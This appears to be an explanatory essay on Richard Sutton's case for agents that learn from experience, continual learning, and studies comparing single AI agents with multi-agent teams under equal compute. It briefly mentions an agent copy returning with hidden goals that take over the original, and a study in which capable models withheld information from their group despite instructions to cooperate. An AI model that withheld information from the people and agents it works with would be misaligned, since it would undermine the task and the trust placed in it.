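The largest change would be in the reward. At present, an expert often judges a model's answer by reading it, before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton want rewards that measure what happened. For a cake recipe, the score would come from people who ate the cake, since someone who only reads the recipe has to guess how it will taste. For the flood-defence report, the reward might depend on how much money the recommended levy raised rather than on how convincing a reader found the argument for it.

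People would still choose the goals. If a user asks for help getting fitter, the system could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, then adjust the combination when the user is unhappy with the results. Silver and Sutton think this would let a little human feedback direct a lot of learning.

Some results take years to arrive. Sutton's answer is temporal difference learning, a method he invented. The agent keeps a value function *V*, which predicts the reward still to come. Each time it moves from situation *s* to situation *s*′ and receives a reward *r*, it computes

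*δ* = *r* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Suppose the reward is 1 if a city adopts the agent's plan and 0 if it doesn't, so *V* is the agent's estimate of the chance of adoption. A good meeting raises that estimate from 0.5 to 0.7. No reward has arrived yet, but *δ* is 0.2, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat what led to the meeting. Sutton described the same process to Patel using the example of a founder whose company may take ten years to pay off.

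Sutton told Patel that language models have no goal, so there is no right thing for them to say and nothing to check their knowledge against. When Patel answered that predicting the next token is a goal, Sutton replied that it isn't a substantive one, because predicting tokens doesn't change the world. His objection fits the first stage of training well, when a model learns to predict the next token, but it is much less convincing for a model like o3, which OpenAI then trained with rewards for completing tasks. Sutton also accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof.

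### A world larger than any agent

Sutton also doubts that any amount of training before release could be enough. His big world hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to rely on approximations and keep updating them.

Suppose an agent must approximate the curve *y* = *x*² but can store only one straight line. While it works near *x* = 1, its best line is *y* = 2*x* − 1. If it moves to *x* = 3, that line gives 5 instead of 9, and the best line becomes *y* = 6*x* − 9. The curve hasn't changed, but the agent must keep learning because it can't store the whole curve at once. A larger agent could store a better approximation, but according to the hypothesis the world would still be too big for it. The world also changes, for instance when a city replaces its flood levy with a bond.

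In the Patel interview, Sutton applied this to ordinary jobs. A new employee becomes useful by learning how particular clients and colleagues behave, and nobody could have taught all of that in advance. He thinks the dream behind language models is that they can learn everything before they start work.

A standard language model keeps the same weights while people use it. AI Engineer, a conference series for software developers, describes two ways to give a model new information without changing its weights. Developers can put the information into the context window, or keep it in a database from which the system retrieves what it needs. On long jobs, the context window fills up quickly. Jerry Tworek, who led work on reasoning at OpenAI before co-founding a startup, discussed this problem on Sequoia Capital's *Training Data* in July 2026. The episode's notes say that Codex has to compress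 its context after about 20 minutes.

Patel objected that a model can learn within its context, for example when it abandons a failing approach to a maths problem and tries another. Sutton didn't accept this as learning. Yet he and Silver wrote in a footnote to their paper that an agent may adapt by any means, including in context. His complaint makes more sense if it is about changes that last. An agent can store a note that a client wants figures in euros, but it is harder to write down everything a good negotiator picks up from a hundred meetings.

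### Updating a network without erasing it

Developers who keep training a model as it works risk catastrophic forgetting, a common problem in neural networks in which learning something new damages what the network learned earlier.

For example, a tiny network might predict how many days a city office takes to answer a client's letter. It uses a weight *w*₀ in every prediction and adds a weight *w*₁ only for a new client. The old client's office takes 10 days, so training has set *w*₀ to 10 and *w*₁ to 0. The new client's office takes 4 days. If the network now trains only on the new client, ordinary training changes both weights by the same amount until they add up to 4, which leaves them at 7 and −3. The new prediction is right, but the network now predicts 7 days for the old client. Keeping *w*₀ at 10 and changing *w*₁ to −6 would have made both predictions right.

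Sutton's proposed remedy includes giving each weight its own step size, which controls how far the weight moves in response to an error. The agent learns the step sizes as well as the weights. In the example, it would need to learn that *w*₀ should move slowly and *w*₁ quickly.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm he helped develop. Ordinary backpropagation adjusts each weight in a network according to how much it contributed to an error. The weights start out random, and this variety helps the network learn. After long training on changing data, many of the network's units (the small calculations that make it up) do almost nothing or duplicate one another, and the network learns new things more slowly. Continual backpropagation scores each unit by how much it contributes and regularly replaces a few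 of the lowest-scoring units with new random ones. A new unit has no influence on the output at first, so adding it does no harm, and the algorithm won't replace it until it has had time to become useful.

Replacing units mainly helps a network keep learning, which is a different problem from forgetting. It preserves old knowledge only to the extent that it spares the units that hold it, and a unit needed for a rare task might have a low score for months and so be replaced. It is still unclear whether learned step sizes and unit replacement could protect the skills of a network as large as a leading language model.

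### An agent that sets its own subproblems

Sutton's design for a complete agent is called OaK, for options and knowledge. An option is a skill, meaning a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, an abstract of one of his talks, lists five steps that the agent repeats throughout its life. A baby with a rattle can illustrate them:

1. The agent forms a feature, something it can notice about its situation. The baby notices the rattling sound.
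2. It sets itself the subproblem of bringing that feature about, so the baby tries to make the sound.
3. It learns an option that solves the subproblem, in this case reaching, gripping and shaking.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts what will follow from using it.
5. It plans with these models, for example by crawling to the rattle first and then shaking it.

Planning with skills greatly reduces search. If a job takes 200 basic actions and the agent has 10 choices at each, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences. If four skills cover the same 200 actions and the agent has 10 skills to choose from, there are only 10,000 plans. The agent can also use the models to answer broader questions than it could with a physics simulator. In Shanghai in July 2026, Sutton gave the example of someone asking whether taking a job would make them happy (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*).

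He also said there that designers should leave defining subproblems entirely to the agent. In an interview with reporters the same day, published by 金 (2026) as *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, he said infants already do this. They play with a toy while they are learning from it and move on when they get bored. He would reward an agent for its progress in learning, so that it chose problems in a similar way.

Sutton admitted in Shanghai that nobody can build OaK yet, and said that artificial general intelligence might be 5, 10 or 20 years away. Some researchers who share his enthusiasm for reinforcement learning doubt the approach. On the podcast TalkRL, one of them agreed that a capable agent needs many of these behaviours but wondered whether people should build them in, since a capable enough learner might develop them when it needed them. This objection resembles Sutton's own argument against hand-built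 systems. His defence is that OaK specifies how an agent finds skills but lets the agent discover which ones it needs.

### Oak Lab

On 13 July 2026, six days before the Shanghai talk, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed announced that they had left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes Sutton calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". Fifteen months earlier, Sutton and Silver had written that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation for the era of experience. Sutton seems to have lost some confidence in current methods since then, but not in the goal.

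Oak Lab wants to build a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Sutton and Javed give themselves five to ten years. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the big labs can't easily follow them, because a new approach gets worse results before it gets better ones. If he is right, outsiders could learn very little from poor early results at Oak Lab.

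### Specialists without a designer

Sutton told Patel that an agent on the job learns "a policy that's specific to the environment". He didn't apply this to specialised agent systems, so what follows is an inference from his views. If two copies of one agent start work, one in a city's finance office and the other at an insurance company, and both keep learning, after a year they will have different skills, predictions and weights. Each will have become a specialist through its own experience, without anyone having written it a role. On this view, hand-written roles and a single frozen model that serves everybody would both become obsolete.

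Patel raised a related point from the philosopher Toby Ord: MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, was a general method for training agents, but each agent could play only one game. Sutton replied that its designers had never tried to make one agent that could play all the games. He said that for a person, chess is one of many situations encountered in life. He is therefore looking for a general way of learning, and how narrow an agent's knowledge became would depend on the situations it encountered.

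Copies might not stay separate, though, because Sutton expects digital agents to share what they learn. One could learn about the world once and pass its knowledge to the next as a starting point. He was also unsure whether an agent that gets more computing power should use it to become more capable itself or to send off a copy that learns about something else and reports back. The copy might have changed too much to merge with the original, or might bring back hidden goals that take over the original. He added that the bitter lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

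### Pretraining as a starting point

Patel's main reply is that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, gives an agent a good starting point for learning from reward. Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to reinforce. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, each with 10 options and only one right choice. An agent choosing at random succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts, so it may never receive a reward. If pretraining has taught it to choose the right step 80% of the time, it succeeds with probability 0.8²⁰, or about once in 87 attempts, and can soon start improving.

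A week after interviewing Sutton, Dwarkesh Patel accepted some of his criticisms in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) but argued that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other and lie on a continuum. In the interview, Patel had compared next-token prediction to trial and error over a very short horizon, since the model predicts a token and the prediction is then checked against the actual one.

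They also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called copying a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

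According to The Next Web's summary, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks language models are more like ghosts distilled from human writing than animals that grow up through experience, but he considers tuning them a legitimate path. Animals don't learn everything from experience either. A foal can stand within hours of birth largely because of what it inherits through evolution, and pretraining could be a crude substitute for that inheritance.

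Sutton told Patel that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and add a scalable method later, but that "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad", perhaps because people get locked into the approach they know. "Always" is too strong, given two examples in his own paper with Silver. They present AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, as an early sign of the era of experience, but it started with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians before generating a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1, another of their examples, also began as a model trained on human text.

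### What the results of 2026 change

In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton argued that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and so can't make real discoveries. In mathematics, at least, this claim was wrong. Three months later OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and in November Claude models helped prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. These systems began with human text and still found proofs that no person had found. Lean confirmed the finished Navier–Stokes proof, but the agents first had to decide which of many partial ideas were worth pursuing.

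The same results make it hard to argue that human text is a bad starting point for discovery, though they don't show that it is the best one. A learner that starts without human data might still overtake today's language models, as AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo.

The proofs also give little evidence about dealing with the physical world or other people. Before any of them appeared, Sutton told Patel that mathematics is different because a system can work out the consequences of assumptions by computation, whereas it has to learn what happens in the world by trying things. An agent can test a lemma a thousand times in an hour, but not a flood levy.

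Proving a theorem doesn't refute Sutton's claim about learning after deployment, since a model can do it without keeping anything it learned in the process. As late as November 2026, Ronak Malde, a co-founder of the startup Trajectory, said on Sequoia Capital (2026) that agents were stuck in "pseudo continual learning" because developers update them in offline batches. He compared this to a paper road map that can't change the route mid-trip.

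Trajectory is trying to shorten the gap between updates while keeping the pretrained model, which combines Patel's starting point with Sutton's aim. A common training method compares 16 attempts at the same task, but a real negotiation happens only once, so Malde's company has developed a variant that learns from a single attempt. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, used the company's tools to train an open model and raised its score on Harvey's own legal benchmark from 4% to 18%. This large improvement from a low base is an early case of a general model becoming a specialist through training for one company's work.

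Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans a "superlearner" that would discover language, mathematics and science without pretraining on human text. It would learn in simulated worlds, which Sutton considers far too simple to stand in for the real one. In October 2026 Silver predicted strong evidence within a year and superintelligence within three.

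## Do several agents beat one when both get the same computation?

We can't answer this question from most early comparisons between teams and single agents, because the two sides didn't get the same computation. If five agents each answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again, they make ten model calls. Researchers have often compared such teams with one model making one call. Anthropic's result for its research system has the same weakness.

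### How large a fair rival has to be

*PACE* gives a formula for how many independent answers one model could produce with the tokens a debate uses. Suppose a single answer takes *c* tokens of reading, for the question and instructions, and *ℓ* tokens of writing. In a debate among *K* agents over *T* rounds, every agent reads the question and writes an answer in every round, which takes *KT*(*c* + *ℓ*) tokens. From the second round on, each agent also reads the latest answers of the other *K* − 1 agents, which adds (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*ℓ*. Dividing the total by the cost of one answer gives

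*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

samples, where *r* = *ℓ* / (*c* + *ℓ*) is the written answer's share of a sample's tokens. With five agents, two rounds and an *r* of 0.5, answering costs as much as 10 samples and reading one another costs as much as another 10. A fair rival is therefore self-consistency with 20 samples. A third round raises the number to 35, or to more than 50 if the agents reread the whole debate each time.

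The formula counts a token read and a token written as equal, but providers usually charge less for reading, so a rival matched on money would get fewer samples. Matching on time would be different again, because 20 samples can run at once, while each round of a debate must wait for the previous one. *PACE* lists six resources that a comparison might match, including money, time and calls to outside tools, and no experiment can match them all.

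The team and the single agent don't always need exactly equal resources, though. Researchers can show that a team helps if it beats a single agent that had at least as much of the stated resource. They can show that it doesn't help if a single agent with no more of that resource does at least as well.

*PACE* applies this rule to nine published studies with 516 team configurations. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single answer and the study also reported a baseline that took several samples. The team failed to beat that baseline in 53 of these comparisons, though most of those 53 teams' leads over a single answer were small enough to be due to chance. Across 474 comparisons with baselines that took several samples or matched the team's resources, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and failed to outscore the baseline in 74%.

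The nine studies are not a random sample. Six are sceptical audits, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Teams trailed by an average of 5.1 points against rivals that took several samples but only 1.2 points against rivals with a matched resource, and the second figure comes from two studies. The one study that compared whole curves of cost and accuracy found teams 2 points ahead. A large general advantage for teams is unlikely given the audit's results, but those results don't show how often a well-chosen team would win.

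### Five votes or a discussion

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of discussion from the effect of extra attempts by scoring the same kind of five-agent team before and after its members talked. The tests used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on seven benchmarks that ranged from arithmetic to medicine. On average, where 1 is perfect, a single run scored 0.670, a two-round debate scored 0.715, and a simple vote on the agents' first answers scored 0.747. The vote also used less computation than the debate, which has to produce those first answers anyway. Longer debates did worse, averaging 0.691 after five rounds.

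The gap between voting and debate depends heavily on arithmetic. Qwen got 81% of the arithmetic problems right in a single run, 99% with a vote and 76% after a two-round debate. On the other six benchmarks, voting and debate were practically tied for Qwen. But for Llama, voting beat debate on five of the seven benchmarks.

Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model of how agents change their minds. Suppose an agent's belief consists of 3 units for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers, including its own, and adds one unit for each. If all five agents started with the same belief, on average 3 answers will be right and 2 wrong. The expected totals are then 6 and 4, so the agent is still right 60% of the time. This makes its chance of being right a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present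 one.

Discussion therefore leaves each agent as accurate as before on average, but it makes the agents more alike, so their majority vote becomes less accurate. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If they talk until they all agree, the majority is right only 60% of the time, because all five votes are now the same.

*PACE* found this kind of conformity when five copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model debated difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds. The copies ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. The debate scored 56.7% using about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 samples scored 58.1% using about 14,000. The difference in scores could be due to chance.

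The martingale result assumes that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. If a sound proof is more convincing than a flawed one, discussion can raise the agents' accuracy. Choi and colleagues improved their debates by giving correct responses more influence, which in practice requires some way of recognising which responses are correct.

### Messages without new evidence

Information theory gives another reason to expect little from a discussion among copies that have all read the same thing. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *S* the evidence every agent receives, and *X*₁ to *X*ₖ any evidence that only one agent has. Let *H* be the transcript of everything the agents write to one another. Then

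*I*(*Y*; *H* | *S*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ | *S*)

The left side is how much someone who already has the shared evidence can learn about the answer from the transcript. It can't exceed the right side, which is how much they could learn from the agents' private evidence. If the agents have no private evidence, both sides are zero, and a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from the discussion.

A message can still help without adding information, just as a model's own reasoning does. Suppose two agents are looking for the prime factors of 1,591. If one works them out and writes "37 × 43", it adds no information, because the factors follow from the number itself, but the other can now check the answer with one multiplication instead of searching for it. The inequality doesn't show whether using the same tokens for longer reasoning or extra samples would have helped more, which is why the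 matched experiments matter.

Agents with different evidence can learn from one another, but only if they share it. *PACE* tests this with puzzles in which five agents choose among four candidates. All of them see four criteria that favour the wrong candidate. Six more criteria favour the right one, and each agent sees two of those. A single agent given all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time, using 777 tokens. The debating team used about 23,600 tokens and chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. In 94% of puzzles, at least one agent failed to mention all of its private criteria. The agents were again copies of a small Llama model, and stronger models may share more, but a team can clearly fail even when its members together have all the necessary facts.

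*PACE* also identifies two ways for communication to help that don't depend on private evidence. An outside checker, such as a set of software tests, can accept good changes and reject bad ones, so that discussion stops pulling correct agents towards wrong answers. Agents built on different models may also make different mistakes. If the errors of *K* voters have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as that of

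*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*)

independent voters. Five voters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.1 they are worth about 3.6. Neither advantage belongs only to teams that communicate, however. A checker can also filter one model's samples, and different models can vote without talking.

### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and teams of agents the same budget of thinking tokens to answer questions that require combining several facts. They define thinking tokens as those used for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. The single agent could use the whole budget in one call. In the main team, a planner split the question into steps, workers took the steps in order and shared the budget, and an aggregator combined their results. Four other team designs used parallel subtasks, assigned roles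 such as fact extractor and sceptic, debate, or several independent answers with a judge.

Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the results were as follows:

| Thinking budget | Single agent | Planner and workers in order | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.370 |
| 500 tokens | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.380 |

With 100 tokens, neither the single agent nor the teams had room for useful reasoning. At every larger budget, the single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with the best. The budget left out the tokens that agents in a team spent reading one another's messages. This favoured the teams, so their failure to win is fairly strong evidence that several agents do not beat one when both get the same computation.

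A single agent can do less computation than a team even when both have the same budget, because Google's Gemini 2.5 models don't necessarily use all the thinking they are allowed. In Tran and Kiela's experiments, the single agent's visible reasoning stopped well short of its limit, while the team's several calls produced more visible reasoning. When the researchers asked the single Gemini agent to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering, its accuracy generally improved.

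### Four kinds of team on six kinds of work

Agents are mostly used for jobs longer than answering a question, in which they call tools and react to the results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks of such jobs. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. They kept the prompts and tools the same throughout.

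In the simplest team, independent agents work in parallel and a final step joins their results without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator that also checks the agents' results. In a decentralised team the agents discuss the task directly, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and direct discussion. The table gives the single agent's average score and the relative change with each of the first two kinds of team.

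| Benchmark | Work | Single agent | Independent agents | Team with orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across web pages | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
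| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

On financial analysis, the orchestrated team raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could study regulation and news, another company filings, and a third the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent worked through the same sources one at a time and didn't study them in enough depth.

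PlanCraft is nearly the opposite. To make a diorite wall, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move six blocks into place and craft the wall. The orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up a recipe takes a moment, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had substantial work to do. On this benchmark, all four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent.

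Direct discussion between agents gave the best results on web research and office work, but the gains were only 9.2% and 5.6%. Using a team lowered performance by 0.3% on average across all benchmarks and designs, though this average is a poor guide to any particular job.

Kim and colleagues matched the computation only roughly. They capped total iterations, but a single agent averaged 7 turns and the teams took between 11 and 44. The teams' losses are therefore better evidence than their gains, by the rule in *PACE*. Teams failed at PlanCraft even with extra turns, whereas some of their improvement on financial analysis may come from doing more work. The single agent also wasn't allowed to make several attempts and choose an answer by vote.

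### The 45% turning point

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to their results to predict when a team is worth using. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*P*

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression reaches zero when *P* is 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. If a single agent already does better than that, the equation predicts that more agents will hurt. The rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

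I wouldn't treat 45% as a precise boundary. The 0.040 estimate has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the other number is right, the turning point could lie between about 0.3 standard deviations below the average score and 0.7 above it. The relation between starting score and number of agents is also no longer statistically secure once the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same benchmark. A single agent that scores high by luck also makes every team look worse by comparison, which would produce some of this pattern by itself.

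The threshold also doesn't account for the type of task. Single agents scored 34.9% on financial analysis and 31.8% on web research, both well below the 45% threshold. An orchestrated team improved on the single agent's score by 80.8% in financial analysis but showed almost no improvement in web research. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, describes the threshold as a practical selection rule and not a universal principle.

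The same study is the source of a widely quoted figure that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a team with an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues estimated this amplification from the tokens in the agents' records, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, but by their count of failed tasks, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. In their equation, error amplification had no significant effect by itself, although it appeared to do more damage where the single agent had a high score.

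The equation explains a modest share of the variation in scores. In January 2026, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) reported an R² of 0.513, where 1 would mean perfect prediction, from 180 configurations on four benchmarks. The published version covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks and reports an R² of 0.373. In 87% of cases, the equation still correctly predicts whether a single agent or a particular kind of team will do best, but that figure is for new configurations on benchmarks that were used to fit the equation. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench contributed only 20 tasks each, so any one score on them could be off by about 20 percentage points.

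All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones score much higher. If the turning point is roughly right, better models will push more and more existing jobs past it, and teams will stop helping on those jobs. Kim and Liu nevertheless conclude that smarter models increase the need for teams, provided the design suits the task. Both could happen if people use better models for harder jobs, where a single agent again scores low.

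### Does intelligence make better colleagues?

The recent paper *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* casts doubt on Walden Yan's expectation that more intelligent models would work together reliably. It tested groups of agents that were instructed to maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it.

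The causes seem fixable. Explicit rules for communicating roughly doubled the results of models that tried to cooperate but did it badly, and small rewards for sharing helped models that held back. Teams may therefore do worse partly because of how developers have trained models so far. This seems to favour training coordination directly over expecting it to emerge as models become more intelligent.

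Coordination still causes problems in ordinary work. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one. With GPT-5.5, a team of specialists and an orchestrator took 36 seconds and 3,160 tokens per decision in a simulated Mars rover mission, while a single agent took 6 seconds and 548 tokens. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* reports no overall improvement from the extra computation.

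### Teams designed by a program

Researchers have also built systems that design teams of agents automatically. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared six such systems with self-consistency using five samples. Some of the six search through possible workflows and keep those that score well, some choose agents separately for each question, and one trains an orchestrator by reinforcement learning. The tests covered science questions, advanced mathematics, software repair and web research, with models including GPT-4o and GPT-5.

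Self-consistency, which samples one model several times and takes the most common answer, usually beat teams of agents, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was advanced mathematics, where some teams built on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro did clearly better. The choice of model mattered more than how the agents were organised. GPT-5 sampled five times beat the most elaborate GPT-4o teams with less than half as many tokens.

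Jwalapuram and colleagues examined the generated teams and found little teamwork. In one system built on GPT-5, the agents all agreed immediately more than 90% of the time, so they were in effect voting. Replacing all its expert roles with plain assistants changed accuracy from 53.4% to 54.4%. In another system, which searched for good workflows, 7 of the 14 final designs just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. The trained orchestrator chose debate for 84.9% of the science questions and 79.2% of the harder mathematics problems, so it had not learned to save its computation-heavy methods for harder problems.

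These benchmarks may put multi-agent systems at a disadvantage because their problems don't divide naturally, so Jwalapuram and colleagues built one whose problems do. Each problem contains 30 days of share prices and several investors' trades, and the task is to find which investor could first, or last, have reached a given profit. Each investor's calculations are independent of the others'. With GPT-5, self-consistency scored 57.0%, and the best automatic system scored 6 percentage points higher at 1.9 times the cost.

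The researchers also designed a team by hand. One agent converts the problem into a fixed format. A Python program then starts a separate chain for each investor, in which one agent extracts the relevant prices and another does the calculations. The program compares the results and picks the winner. This team scored 96.5% with GPT-5 at about the same cost as self-consistency. With the open model GPT-OSS, the score rose from 26.1% to 36.1%. The team did not help GPT-4o, which made too many extraction and calculation errors.

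It isn't clear how much of that success comes from having several agents. *PACE* points out that the expert team had a program to keep track of the investors and compare dates, while self-consistency had only the model. A better test would give one agent the same program and let it handle the investors one at a time, with a fresh context for each. If it also scored 96.5%, the code and the short contexts would explain the success.

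### For and against Sutton

These experiments support Sutton's historical pattern in one respect. Repeated sampling, which is about as general as a method can be, beat most of the elaborate designs. The method contains no knowledge of finance or biology, and it improves with more computation up to a point. Giving agents job titles, the part of these systems that most resembles hand-built knowledge, contributed almost nothing. GPT-5 also easily beat organised teams of GPT-4o agents, which fits the pattern.

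But Sutton also advises people to let search and learning find solutions, and the automatic designers did that. They lost to a five-way vote on most tests and to human experts on the share-price problems. A defender of Sutton can reply that the searches had too little computation or too narrow a choice of parts, and that several did rediscover sampling. The experts also knew exactly how the problems had been generated, and few companies understand their customers' problems that well.

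The evidence is weakest on how the comparison changes as the same team of agents and the same single agent get successively better models, which matters most to the forecast.

### Which work suits a team

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, made such a comparison with three models of increasing ability: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-27B. They began with a formula for what happens when one agent hands over to another. Let *M* be everything the first agent has in its context and *m* the note it passes on. The gain from the handover is

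*H*(*M* | *m*) − *β*Δ

The first term measures how much context the note leaves out, and so how much less the next agent has to read. Δ is the information that the next agent needed but that is missing from the note. The weight *β* is larger for stronger models because they can find what they need in a cluttered context, so a short note helps them less.

The formula is more useful as a way of thinking than as a calculation. It counts everything left out as a benefit, even what would have done no harm, and Yu and colleagues infer *β* from a model's general ability instead of measuring it. But the formula does suggest asking how much one agent in any proposed team has to tell the next.

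In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, one agent looks for an object and another uses it, so the note passed between them only has to give the object's location and state. The team beat a single agent that followed the same plan and kept its full context, by 19.4 percentage points with the weakest model, 15.7 with the middle one and 2.3 with the strongest. In WorkBench, later steps depend on exact identifiers, times and email addresses from earlier ones, and the team did worse than the single agent with all three models. The result varied most between models in trip planning, where the team led by 16.1 points with GPT-4o-mini and trailed by 23.3 with Qwen3.5-27B on requirements that applied to the whole trip.

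These comparisons still favour the teams, because a single agent can do worse when it has to follow somebody else's plan. On ALFWorld, a single agent that could choose its own approach scored 36.6%, 50.7% and 90.3% with the three models, and the team scored 54.5%, 55.2% and 89.5%. The team's lead fell from 17.9 points to 4.5 and then disappeared.

A team is therefore most likely to beat a single agent when the parts of a job are independent and each result fits in a short note. Its chances also improve when a single agent would have to work with a long, cluttered context, as Tran and Kiela predicted, and when the single agent's success rate is low. Jobs that require many tools are less promising, because Kim and colleagues found that teams' inefficiency did more harm on those jobs. An outside checker makes a team safer, though the single agent should have it too.

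Most jobs have parts of both kinds. In the flood-defence report, twelve agents could each find out how one city pays for its sea wall and return a paragraph with a source. If the client then asks how to divide a fixed national grant among those cities, one agent should read all twelve paragraphs and decide every city's share, because each share depends on the others.

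## Do scaffolds lose their value as models improve?

If better models make scaffolds pointless, the advantage of a scaffolded model over the same model with minimal scaffolding should shrink with each generation. But model improvements affect the value of a scaffold's prompts, fixed workflows, memory and tools differently.

A scaffold's lead can also shrink just because a better model has fewer failures to prevent. Suppose a planner prevents a quarter of an agent's failures. If the agent completes 40% of tasks without it, the planner adds 15 percentage points. With a better model that completes 80%, the planner adds only 5, although it still prevents a quarter of the failures. The model has outgrown the planner only if the share of failures the planner prevents has fallen too.

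### Telling a model to think

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to think step by step before it answers. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 test of this instruction by Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School, who ran 25 trials per question. According to that summary, the instruction helped models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but made a negligible difference to dedicated reasoning models. The 2026 paper's own experiments help explain why the benefit has declined.

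The usual measure of the benefit is accuracy with the instruction minus accuracy when the model is asked for the answer alone. But many models reason in writing even then. Ariel and colleagues therefore also forced a direct answer by writing its opening words and stopping the model after 16 more tokens.

Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, gave long answers to 79% of a set of competition mathematics questions even when told to show no working. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy by only 2.7 points over its answers under that instruction, but by 16.0 points over answers that were forced to be short. If chain-of-thought prompting matters only for the 21% of questions that the model would otherwise answer briefly, it should add about 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, which is close to the measured 2.7.

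Reasoning still helped this model a great deal, but asking for it had become nearly redundant. The same pattern held across 29 smaller models. For each extra point of a model's direct accuracy, the gain from reasoning rose by about 1.07 points when measured against forced answers, but by only 0.03 points when the models could write freely.

An old prompt can also reduce accuracy. A common technique is to show a model five solved examples with only their answers. On school mathematics, this raised the accuracy of forced answers by 2.9 points on average, but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when the models could write freely. The examples led the models to answer briefly, and the share of long answers fell from 44% to 4%.

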